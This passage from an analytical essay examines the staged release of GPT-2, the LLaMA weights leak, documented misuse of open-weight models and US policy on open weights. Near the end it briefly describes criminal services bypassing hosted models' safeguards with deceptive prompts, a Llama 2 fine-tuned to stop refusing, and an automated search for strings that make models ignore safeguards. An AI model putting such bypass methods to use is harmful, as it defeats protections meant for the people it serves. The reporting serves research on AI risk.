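A decision about releasing a powerful technology affects people outside the company that built it, but the company has its own commercial interests and its staff are rarely experts on elections or fraud. EFF doubted that any research organisation could objectively judge the ethical effects of its own work. It complained that OpenAI had published a short list of dangers without detailed analysis or any way for independent researchers to test its claims.

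EFF also worried that withholding GPT-2 would set a bad example. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their work secret, and the custom of publishing was one of the few pressures against this. If a respected lab could ignore that custom in the name of safety, others would have an excuse to do the same. This worry was reasonable, since OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through hosted access in 2020.

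The Salesforce researchers had consulted the Partnership on AI because they thought voluntary moratoriums had a poor record. Before releasing the model, they also tried to imagine how people might misuse it. But Salesforce still made the decision itself, and Shevlane thought its process was not particularly transparent either.

Publishing is also a decision that one party makes for everyone. The Brown students consulted the public no more than OpenAI had, and whoever posted the LLaMA files did so anonymously. In his letter, Zuckerberg presents open models as a way to keep a few companies from holding too much power, but Meta alone decided to publish its models and on what terms. Openness gives more people control over how they use a model, but no say in whether it should be public. Someone who thinks OpenAI had no right to decide alone should therefore object equally to the students' decision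 to release a replica.

Zellers acknowledged in The Gradient that his team had made up its rules for sharing Grover "in a completely unilateral way", and that another group with a bigger model might choose different ones. As a rough alternative, he suggested that researchers could study the code of a smaller model and reviewers could then vote on whether to publish the full weights. Such a vote would have taken the decision away from OpenAI, Gokaslan, Cohen and Zellers himself.

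## The view that a delay is worth having even if it ends

The dispute over openness was about whether outsiders should have GPT-2's weights, but the people who ran the staged release cared at least as much about when outsiders would get them. OpenAI had said in February 2019 that other researchers could reproduce its results, so it did not expect the restraint to last, and the Brown students' release doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI was wrong to delay. If a temporary delay can be worthwhile, its value depends on what people did with the time.

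Solaiman and colleagues write in OpenAI's November report that OpenAI wanted time to study each version before releasing the next and to give other researchers a chance to work on countermeasures. The general public could also use the time to adapt to a world in which it is wise to mistrust "everything they read a little more".

OpenAI also wanted to practise withholding research. A year before GPT-2, some of its staff had joined academics from Oxford and Cambridge in writing a report on the malicious use of AI, which asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing. One of them told Shevlane that talking about publication norms was easy and that doing something was harder. Cameron, another OpenAI employee, said that withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing". He thought that researchers had to start changing their norms while this still seemed "like a big joke", or they wouldn't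 be ready in five years, when it would matter. Shlegeris had made much the same argument to Leahy. Mistakes made while practising on a harmless model would also have minor consequences.

Cameron also wanted OpenAI to speak first. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar model. He took this to mean that other labs were about to present the technology without any warning. This helps explain why OpenAI announced GPT-2 rather than keeping it private.

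### Four partnerships

In May 2019, OpenAI offered to share the larger versions of GPT-2 with outside researchers. The offer led to four partnerships, but only two of the partners had findings in the November report.

| Partner | Subject | Findings by November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell University | Whether readers believe news stories written by GPT-2 | Credibility scores for three model sizes |
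| Middlebury Institute of International Studies | How terrorists and extremists could use GPT-2 | Fine-tuned copies wrote text that fitted an ideology |
| University of Oregon | Biases in GPT-2's output | None yet |
| University of Texas at Austin | Detecting GPT-2's text after fine-tuning | None yet |

OpenAI gave partners the model under a legal agreement, access through a secure interface, or both. Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the agreement for other labs to copy. Partners could use the model only for the approved project and could not pass it on or make money from it. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting to a publisher. OpenAI could forbid publication only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partners'.

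These terms protected the weights, and no partner is known to have leaked them. They also gave OpenAI a narrow veto over research on its own product, and they took a long time to negotiate. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that developers could instead vet researchers once and give them several models on the same terms, an approach they compare with the sharing of genetic data.

### How credible readers found the stories

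In the first of two experiments included in OpenAI's report, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch used the opening of a New York Times article to generate 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions of GPT-2, and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure was around 75% for the two larger versions, about the same as for the real article.

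Someone who wanted to flood a website with fake news could not pick the best stories by hand, so the second experiment skipped that step. OpenAI used each version to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per version through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a score between 1 and 10.

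The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 on average, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 1.5-billion version 6.91. With so few readers, the gap between the last two could easily be due to chance, although 19 readers gave full marks to the largest version and 14 to the next largest.

OpenAI treated this as a reason to release the largest version. But the bigger jump was from 355 million to 774 million parameters. OpenAI had released the 774-million version in August, when it already knew from the first experiment that readers found its best stories about as credible as the New York Times. Comparing each version only with the one before also makes every release look like a small step, even when the steps add up to a large change.

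Readers' comments give some idea of how far the public had adapted. Eight months after OpenAI's announcement, some suspected "fake news", but none wrote that the author might be a machine. One reader, given a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars, complained only that it made no sense. Kreps and McCain had not asked directly about machine authorship, so some readers may have wondered about it without saying so.

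Kreps, McCain and Brundage published the full research in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), a year after OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2. They found that people were largely unable to tell machine-written news from human-written news, but that reading machine-written news did little to change their views on policy. The second finding bears most directly on OpenAI's fear of propaganda, but it came too late to inform the release. It is also only partly reassuring, because the Russian agency that spread misinformation during the 2016 American election wanted to entrench people's attitudes rather than change them, as Kreps and McCain note in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*.

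### Training GPT-2 on extremist writing

At the Middlebury Institute, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie asked whether extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned four copies of the model, each on a different collection of texts: manifestos by white supremacists who had carried out or attempted mass shootings, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writing, and Marxist-Leninist works such as Mao's Little Red Book. They had each copy continue the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" about 50 times, and used the last sentence of each result to prompt more text.

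Most of the passages fitted the ideology and used its vocabulary, but the copies sometimes reproduced opinions that their source texts opposed. Anders Breivik's manifesto sets out arguments against Christianity in order to refute them, and the white-supremacist copy wrote several lines urging the left to destroy Christianity before returning to attacks on Islam.

The Middlebury researchers had turned a vague worry into something others could check, but they measured only which words and topics appeared in the output. They planned to ask experts and ordinary readers to tell the output from real extremist writing, but had not done so when OpenAI released the largest model. Anyone could also have repeated their procedure with the smaller versions that OpenAI had already published.

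It is unclear what finding would have stopped the release. The Middlebury work gave OpenAI a reason for more caution and the Cornell work a reason for less, and Solaiman and colleagues admit that weighing harms against benefits before publication was difficult. They recommend that the field develop principled ways to do this, but they name no result that would have led OpenAI to keep the largest version private.

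Both groups wrote up their main results in October 2019, about two months after Gokaslan and Cohen had put a similar model online. The results could still inform OpenAI's decision about its own weights, but they came too late to help anyone prepare before such a model became public.

### The researchers who were left out

Nearly all AI researchers outside the four partners had to wait for the public releases. Shevlane thinks the wait weakened the staged release, partly because it gave people a reason to build their own models.

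Rowan Zellers's team asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2. According to Zellers, OpenAI offered only a demonstration of one of the smaller versions, without the weights or any control over how the program chose its words. The team decided it couldn't do its research that way and built Grover. Gokaslan and Cohen, whose replica relied on Grover's code, had also wanted to study GPT-2 and did not get access. By turning these researchers away, OpenAI probably helped bring about the release that ended the delay.

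OpenAI had a reasonable case for choosing partners from outside computer science. An employee whom Shevlane calls Robin told him that AI researchers could help a lot with detection, but that nobody in the field had "a clue" how people might use such a model to topple governments in East Africa. This justifies including experts on terrorism and disinformation, but does not explain why OpenAI had only four partners. Zellers shared the largest Grover much more widely, and nobody is known to have leaked it.

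### Work on publication norms

The dinner that OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held in March 2019 ended without agreement, but it may still have had some effect. One guest, a senior person at a large company lab, had recently designed its process for reviewing papers before publication. A Partnership employee told Shevlane that this guest left keen to find out whether the lab should add a check for malicious uses.

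In June OpenAI and the Partnership began a longer project on norms. By November, Solaiman and colleagues write, several member organisations were trying out procedures based on it, including Salesforce, which used them in deciding to publish CTRL. That decision was a legitimate result of a project meant to help researchers weigh openness against risk, but it did nothing to prolong the delay.

In its 2021 recommendations, the Partnership asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work, labs to consider those harms earlier in a project, and conferences to take them into account when reviewing papers. A researcher could follow these recommendations and still put a model's weights online the same day. OpenAI had hoped to establish that a lab may take its time over a release, but the field never adopted a shared rule about that.

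### What the warning cost

In his 2024 retrospective, Clark recalls that people saw the delay as odd marketing for a trinket, a breach of academic norms, or the work of young people who did not understand the world they were making claims about.

He partly agrees with them. He writes that all the misuses OpenAI listed happened, but mostly years later, with much better models, and with less serious effects so far than he had expected. OpenAI had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, although very few organisations had that much skill and money. Misuse spread once companies built simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's list did not include what he considers probably the most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade text to make money online. He also thinks OpenAI should have run more experiments. It compared machine-written news with real news, but ran no tests to support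 its warning that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others.

Even a careful developer will often seem to have exaggerated. Suppose a company issues a warning whenever it sees a one-in-ten chance that a model will do serious harm. If its estimates are accurate, nine out of ten warnings will look like false alarms, and outsiders will struggle to tell the company apart from one that wants attention. OpenAI said it was unsure of its decision, but people who think AI companies exaggerate still cite GPT-2 as an early example.

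OpenAI's wish to rehearse a careful release made the problem worse. A school tells its pupils when a fire alarm is only a drill, but OpenAI presented GPT-2 both as a possible danger and as an experiment in caution. When the danger did not appear, the experiment looked foolish too.

Nobody has measured how much credibility OpenAI lost. Governments still listened to later warnings and held international AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The damage was probably greater among AI researchers, and a norm of delay would need their cooperation.

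Clark also suspects that the delay led to more replications than publishing the model would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This fits Leahy, who found the secrecy attractive, and partly fits the Brown students. But extra replications could only shorten the delay, and publishing everything in February would have meant no delay at all. A better comparison would be with a staged release that gave many more researchers access.

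He does not list the delay among the things he would still defend. He stands by OpenAI's other proposal of February 2019, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society, because it would be useful whatever happens. He has become wary of policies built around one confident forecast, such as requiring a licence to develop AI, since governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He also argues that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls more than a hundredfold in five years. That is a strong objection to keeping a model like GPT-2 private for good, but a much weaker one to holding it back for a few months to study it.

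### What LLaMA's seven days bought

Little comparable seems to have come out of the week between Meta's announcement of LLaMA and the leak. Meta hoped that approved researchers would study problems such as bias and false statements, but they barely had time to download the files and get them running. OpenAI's partnerships took about five months from the first invitation to the October results. OpenAI reserved 30 days for reading a partner's manuscript, about four times as long as Meta's whole restriction lasted.

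The week's delay before the LLaMA weights leaked gave the public little useful warning. People already knew that machines could write fluent text, because ChatGPT had been open to everyone since November 2022. They could have used a warning about what might be done with a capable model that no company supervised, but Meta had said very little about that.

OpenAI limited the risk of a leak by taking on only four partners, and learned relatively little from them. Meta accepted applications from around the world, which could have produced far more research if the weights had stayed private.

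Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by testing a model before they announce it, when fewer people have access to it and outsiders have less reason to copy it. Meta did some of this for Llama 2. Such testing still helps if the weights spread on the first day, but it doesn't give the people who might be harmed any time to prepare.

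## Whether harm followed

A delay protects people only from harm that an earlier release would have caused. OpenAI in 2019 and the critics of the LLaMA release in 2023 named the harms they expected, so their predictions can be compared with the cases that researchers, journalists and security companies have documented since.

OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could be used for fake news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing. When LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish said on Twitter to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The two senators who wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in June 2023 also warned of fraud, malware and harassment.

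| Prediction | Closest documented case | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: fake news | Experiments with readers; no known campaign | The three larger versions |
| GPT-2: impersonation | Twitter bots that imitated well-known people | GPT-2 and older methods, sizes unclear |
| GPT-2: faked posts | A student's test on a US government website | The smallest version |
| GPT-2: spam and phishing | Forum discussions; no working tool found | None |
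| LLaMA: phishing and fraud | Criminal chatbot services | Mostly hosted models; one descendant of the first LLaMA |
| LLaMA: malware and hacking | Theft of employees' login details | Possibly Llama 2 |
| LLaMA: harassment | No clear case; sexual chatbots come closest | The first LLaMA |

### What OpenAI could see in 2019

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 throughout the staged release. Solaiman and colleagues sort the likely abusers by skill into curious or ideologically motivated people with few resources, programmers who could build a tool for spamming websites, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. To track the less skilled ones, OpenAI's staff read websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They also consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence.

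OpenAI found people talking about misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage in February, but the talk had died down by mid-May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. A few announced explicit plans, but OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code. By November some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had started writing the software.

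OpenAI acknowledged that it could not monitor state agencies or sophisticated criminals in this way, although it thought these groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model. It left that work to governments and specialist companies. Solaiman and colleagues mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but do not say which governments or why.

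OpenAI found no misuse, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely it was to notice any. If ten groups had quietly used GPT-2 for spam and OpenAI had a 10% chance of noticing each one, it would have missed all ten about 35% of the time. With a 50% chance of noticing each, it would have missed all ten only about once in 1,000 times. Nobody knows the real figure. The monitoring makes it unlikely that many amateurs were misusing GPT-2 openly, but a criminal with a working tool had little reason to post about it.

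OpenAI's forecast about how misuse would spread has held up better than its fears about GPT-2 itself. In November 2019 it expected unskilled people to become a substantial threat once somebody built an easy interface for producing text in bulk, though it could not say when. Jack Clark's 2024 retrospective describes something close to this after companies launched products such as ChatGPT.

### A thousand fake comments

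American government agencies must invite public comments before adopting many kinds of rule, and they now accept them online. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, describes testing whether a machine could flood one of these consultations. He wanted to make sure the agencies understood the possible consequences of their policies, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020).

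Weiss chose a consultation on Idaho's proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments from earlier consultations and wrote a bot to submit the results automatically. Between 26 and 30 October 2019 the bot submitted 1,001 comments, 55% of the 1,810 the agency received. Many made relevant points about costs and coverage, and some described invented personal experiences. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

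Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) reports that the website began to block one of the internet addresses the bot was using, but comments from the other addresses got through. Weiss also recruited 108 people online and trained them on easier examples. They classified the bot's comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

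Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published on the day of the announcement, and free fine-tuning code that a programmer had posted. His test would have worked just as well if the Brown students had released nothing and OpenAI had kept the three larger versions private, because a small model can stay on the subject for a comment of about a hundred words.

In a message quoted on a web-standards mailing list, someone who was evidently Weiss wrote that the finding showed the weakness of government websites more than the power of AI. The writer thought the sites were so easy to manipulate that even 2019 methods would work.

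Other possible cases are harder to connect with a particular model. In a 2021 study, Tiziano Fagni and colleagues collected tweets from 23 bots, some using GPT-2, that imitated 17 people. But they searched largely for accounts that mentioned machine-written text, so they mostly found openly automated accounts. These were closer to parody than to the impersonation OpenAI had in mind.

More worrying evidence came in 2021, when Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov noticed scientific papers full of strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Many of the papers had appeared in one journal. When they ran a detector designed for GPT-2 on the journal's recent abstracts, it flagged an unusually large share as machine-written. However, the odd phrases may have come from software that replaces words with synonyms to disguise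 copying. A detector's score cannot show which program produced a text or, if it was GPT-2, which size of the model.

### Which Llama?

People who misused a Llama model could have got it with Meta's approval in 2023, from the leaked files, or by using Llama 2 or a later version, which Meta published itself. Misuse can be attributed to the leak only if it involved the leaked files, but news reports often call the model just "Llama". Dates help to some extent, because anything built on Llama before 18 July 2023, when Llama 2 came out, must have used the first version.

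The sexual chatbots pass this test. In June 2023 the Washington Post described Allie, a chatbot that posed as an 18-year-old woman and acted out sexual scenes with users, including violent abuse. Its maker built it on LLaMA because the well-known hosted models refuse such requests. The maker defended it as about the safest way to explore a fantasy, since no other person took part.

Meta's licence allowed only noncommercial research, which a sex chatbot hardly is, so Allie's maker had either broken the licence or never signed it. The harm is harder to judge. Nobody had to read Allie's messages without asking for them, so this was quite different from the harassment the senators feared. Critics could still worry about how such chatbots affect their users, but it would be a stretch to say that they fulfilled the senators' prediction.

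Criminals have also advertised their own chatbots. The best known, WormGPT, came to public attention in July 2023, when the security company SlashNext described it as a tool for writing fraudulent business emails. Its developer said he had built it on GPT-J, EleutherAI's open model from 2021, which was much weaker than the larger LLaMA models but apparently good enough for him.

Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University studied this market more systematically in a 2024 paper. They found 212 malicious services and identified eight language models behind them. Most were hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safeguards the operators had bypassed with deceptive prompts. One was a version of Llama 2 that somebody had fine-tuned to stop it refusing requests. Another, Pygmalion-13B, was a role-playing model that hobbyists had made from the first LLaMA. Pygmalion-13B is the clearest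 link between the weights of February 2023 and malicious services, but it is a minor part of the market, and the study could not show whether its makers had used leaked or approved copies.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, mentions that Llama 2 may have helped attackers download other people's login details. Meta had released Llama 2 to the public, so any such help would be unrelated to the leak.

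Military use is the hardest case to attribute to the leak. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing military intelligence. Both the first LLaMA and Llama 2 came in that size. If the researchers used the first, they probably had a leaked copy, since Meta is unlikely to have approved them. If they used Llama 2, they could have downloaded it like anyone else, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

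The researchers had added only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau of Meta called a drop in the ocean. They did not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. The same Reuters report described a second paper, in which researchers at a state-owned aviation company used Llama 2 to plan electronic warfare. Three days after the report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use its models.

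### Open-weight models in 2025

The strongest evidence of harmful use comes from later models. In September 2025, Recorded Future, an American company that tracks online threats, reported on a pro-Russian network it calls CopyCop, which runs hundreds of fake news websites. The network had earlier relied on OpenAI's models, but Recorded Future found that by 2025 it was producing articles on its own computers with versions of Meta's Llama 3 that no longer refused requests.

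This is almost exactly what OpenAI warned about in 2019, and it happened about six years later with a model that Meta had released on purpose. The network already had access to hosted models, but no company could cut off a model running on the network's own computers. The report is stronger evidence about the production of fake news than about its effects, because a website can publish thousands of articles that hardly anybody reads or believes.

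In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware, later known as LameHug, that used a language model to write commands for searching an infected computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. The malware reached the model, an open-weight one from the Chinese company Alibaba, over the internet through Hugging Face's service. A host could have cut off this access. The case is therefore an example of misuse of an open-weight model, but it doesn't involve what worries people most about such models, which is that no one can stop a user who has a copy of the weights.

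Neither case involves the first LLaMA, and by 2025 people had little reason to use it because better models were free. Any direct harm from the leak was therefore probably concentrated in 2023, especially in the roughly twenty weeks before Meta released Llama 2.

### How much the weights added

Criminals sent phishing emails long before 2023, and a criminal who wrote one with LLaMA might otherwise have used ChatGPT or an old template. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore focuses on *marginal risk*, meaning how much an open-weight model adds to the misuse already possible with hosted models or older tools such as search engines. Its six steps for assessing this risk borrow from the way computer security experts analyse threats.

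Here are the six steps for the attack that Weiss tested, with GPT-2 as the open-weight model:

1. *Identify the threat.* Somebody wants to distort a government consultation by submitting large numbers of fake comments. A lobbying group could do this, or one person with basic programming skills.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites equally. About 96% came from programs that swapped words in a template. Eight phrases with three alternatives each give 3^8, or 6,561, versions of one sentence.
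3. *Describe the existing defences.* Researchers could identify the 2017 comments afterwards because they shared a template. A website can also block an internet address that sends too many comments, as the Medicaid site did with one of Weiss's.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* GPT-2 wrote comments that didn't share a template, so the 2017 method of finding fakes would probably have failed, and human readers could not spot them either. This is a real addition to the older risk. But the smallest version was sufficient, so the largest version and its replicas added nothing that anybody has demonstrated.
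5. *Consider how easily defences could improve.* Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Solaiman and colleagues also point to information other than the text, such as how long someone took to write it and how many accounts share an address. These defences work whoever or whatever wrote the comment.
6. *State the assumptions.* The analysis assumes that agencies would fix their websites and that nobody had already done the same as Weiss without confessing. It also matters how agencies use comments. They have to consider the arguments and are not supposed to count votes, so a thousand comments making the same point should have less influence than their number suggests.

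GPT-2 as a whole modestly increased the risk of this attack, but the weights that OpenAI withheld and the Brown students released added almost nothing to it.

The obvious harm to examine for LLaMA is personalised phishing, in which a fraudster sends each target a message mentioning their job, family or interests. Fraudsters were already writing such messages by hand, and by March 2023 they also had ChatGPT and several weaker open-weight models. In a 2023 study, Julian Hazell used two of OpenAI's hosted models to write personalised messages for more than 600 British members of Parliament, each for a fraction of a cent. He did not send them. His experiment demonstrated that language models make such messages cheap to write, but it could not show what LLaMA added because it didn't use LLaMA.

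Existing defences apply to all of these messages. Email providers filter by sender and suspicious links as well as by wording, so a filter that stops a human fraudster's message will often stop a machine's. With LLaMA, a fraudster could work without anyone seeing what he was doing, refusing his requests or closing his account. But he needed the skill to run the model, and Lin and colleagues found that criminals mostly preferred to get round the safeguards of hosted models.

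Defenders can improve filters, and companies can require a phone call before any payment, although cloned voices now make such a call less reassuring. The main uncertainty is that nobody has counted phishing messages by the model that wrote them. The evidence suggests a small marginal risk, but this estimate rests on how criminals behaved in the cases that came to light. NTIA thought that phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term way open weights help attackers.

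The method can also show a large risk, as when Kapoor and colleagues apply it to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images existed before, and one earlier bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open-weight image generators let people with no skill make convincing pictures of a chosen person on a phone or laptop, and the developer cannot stop them. Several incidents were documented, and defences were poor. Open weights had already done clear harm here by early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws. However, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and models have improved a great deal since.

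"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing technology, and found six incomplete. It noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. The shortage of good studies favours release if developers may release a model unless somebody demonstrates harm, but it favours waiting if developers must demonstrate safety first. Assessing marginal risk does not settle which side has to prove its case. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, though this doesn't make the steps any less useful.

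### The US government's assessment

President Biden ordered a report on open weights in October 2023, and NTIA published it on 30 July 2024 after collecting 332 public comments. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government leave open-weight models unrestricted for now, collect evidence about their risks, compare the models with the leading hosted ones, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

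NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from the same kind of model with private weights, greater than the risk from other technology and smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from weights that were already public.

The last condition makes sense for policy, because restricting a new model achieves little if people can already download an equivalent. But it also means every release lowers the measured risk of the next one. After the Brown students published OpenGPT-2, OpenAI's own largest version had almost no marginal risk. After the leak, Llama 2 added less marginal risk than it would have if LLaMA had stayed private. A series of releases could therefore do substantial harm in total without any one of them failing the test. NTIA recognised part of this problem and warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

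The assessment also excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which leaves out every size of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the easiest LLaMA to run on a home computer. NTIA called this a limitation and noted that small models were catching up with the past performance of larger ones.

Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify keeping a model private may appear only after its release. Developers can look for such evidence beforehand. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that the result was still less capable than its hosted model o3, and only slightly better than existing open-weight models in biology. Outsiders had to trust OpenAI's choice of tests, but OpenAI ran them while it could still decide not to release the model.

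NTIA does not appear to have published a revised assessment of the risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and government policy has since moved from tolerating open weights to promoting them. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on encouraging open models, which it argues could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", as FedScoop (2025) reported. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* notes that NTIA received the job of encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

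*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the administration would leave such models out of its voluntary safety reviews. That November, a White House official again described the policy as "strong support", according to *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* in The Straits Times. The government has treated some hosted models more strictly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

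None of these decisions rests on new evidence that open weights are safe. The exemption also removes one way to gather the evidence NTIA wanted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objected that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help people spread infectious diseases. In 2024 NTIA found that no existing model, open or hosted, helped with biological weapons more than the internet did. That finding is two years old and is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and the loudest supporter of open weights, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, sells the chips that run them.

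### Harm that nobody would have recorded

Companies that host models can read what their users type, and some publish reports on the abuse they find. Nobody has equivalent records for a downloaded model. Comparisons therefore overstate the abuse of hosted models relative to downloaded ones. Lin and colleagues' list of criminal services may have the same bias, since a service that runs entirely on its owner's computer is harder to examine.

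In February 2025 OpenAI reported that people apparently working for Chinese security agencies had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring protests on Western social media. The tool seemed to run on one of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI learned of it only because its makers also used ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosts. If they had used Llama for the debugging, the tool might have remained unknown.

Text also carries no reliable mark of the model that generated it. People rename, merge and fine-tune models, and sellers of criminal software have good reason to lie about which model it uses. So even when investigators can prove that a message was machine-generated, they usually can't tell whether it came from GPT-2, a leaked LLaMA model or something else.

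Some harm would be invisible even with perfect records. If free weights made spam slightly cheaper, millions of people might each have received a few more unwanted messages, none worth investigating on its own. Other effects are indirect. The leak attracted programmers who made it much easier to run language models on ordinary computers, and their work now helps people use or misuse every open-weight model. Counting only crimes committed with the leaked files would miss this effect, along with any damage to publication norms of the kind Buck Shlegeris feared in 2019.

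Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only risks people have already thought of. OpenAI's 2019 list of risks had the same limit, since it left out the low-grade text that people now mass-produce for money.

Despite these gaps, a large wave of fraud or propaganda based on GPT-2 would have been hard to miss, and nobody reported one. A moderate amount of undetected fraud using LLaMA is quite possible, but the criminals who were discovered had other models available and mostly used them.

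### Benefits of the releases

Solaiman and colleagues record that by November 2019 people were using GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar, write poetry and run games and chatbots. Most of this work began with the smaller versions. The largest version proved especially useful to researchers studying how language models work inside. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used it to find where a model stores a fact, and changed the stored information so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Outsiders could not have done this through hosted access, because it required altering the weights. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a description of what each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 responds to.

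The marginal test applies to benefits too. Meng and Bau's work came years after OpenAI had published the model itself, so the Brown students deserve no credit for it. They did give other researchers an early model of GPT-2's size and the OpenWebText dataset. The dataset was probably more valuable, and they could have published it without the weights.

Open-weight models also let hospitals and banks process confidential records without sending them to an AI company, and let people adapt a model to languages its developer neglected. Kapoor and colleagues list both among the benefits of openness, along with research that a hosted model's safeguards would block. The first LLaMA contributed to these benefits mainly by starting the work, since Llama 2 soon replaced it.

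One of the most useful discoveries made with the first LLaMA also shows how hard it is to separate benefits from harms. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, used Vicuna, a chatbot that academics had fine-tuned from LLaMA, to search automatically for strings of characters that would make it ignore its safeguards. They needed the weights to run the search. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other hosted models whose weights they had never seen. Before publishing, the researchers warned the companies, which learned of a weakness that their own testing had not fixed. Anyone else with a copy of LLaMA could have run the same search without warning anybody.

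## How long the weights would otherwise have stayed in

Gokaslan, Cohen and the LLaMA leaker are responsible only for how much earlier the public got the weights because of them. If someone else would have published equivalent weights the next day, each of them changed almost nothing. People who think the restraint was futile assume the weights would have come out soon anyway, while people who valued the delay assume it would have lasted long enough to be useful.

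We can only estimate how much longer the weights would have stayed in, using the dates of later releases. The estimate is rough because each release may have changed what other developers did next, but in some cases we can tell whether a later developer was already working toward its own release.

### GPT-2: twenty days or seventy-five

Salesforce published CTRL on 11 September 2019, 20 days after OpenGPT-2. If the Brown students had kept their model private and nothing else had changed, the public would have waited 209 days instead of 189 after OpenAI's announcement for a model of that size.

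Salesforce almost certainly started CTRL before the students published. Its paper gives a training time of about two weeks, which leaves less than a week for everything else if the team began on 22 August. Its arguments for publishing, about reproducible science and helping defenders, didn't depend on someone else going first. The students' release may still have made the decision more comfortable, since Salesforce could no longer be blamed for breaking the delay.

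OpenAI published its own largest version 75 days after OpenGPT-2, but that gap is a poor measure of the students' effect. OpenAI had been taking other groups' replications into account since May, and without any it might have waited beyond November, in which case the students made the weights available more than 75 days early. But if Salesforce was going to publish in September regardless, OpenAI's date hardly matters to anyone who simply wanted a model of that ability, so the 75 days are the better figure only if Salesforce would have held back too.

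The two figures also show how hard it is to blame any one group. The students brought public access forward by 20 days, given that Salesforce was about to publish, and Salesforce brought it forward by none, because the students had already published. If both had waited, the public would probably have had nothing comparable until OpenAI's release, since the Grover team published its largest model only after others had. Together the two groups brought access forward by about 75 days, although their separate contributions add up to only 20. Each group can truthfully cite the other's release, which supports Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to excusing a release because somebody else would soon publish.

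Leahy had planned to publish on 1 July, before either release and 52 days before the students'. If his model had been as good as he first believed, his decision not to publish would have preserved more of the delay than the students' release removed.

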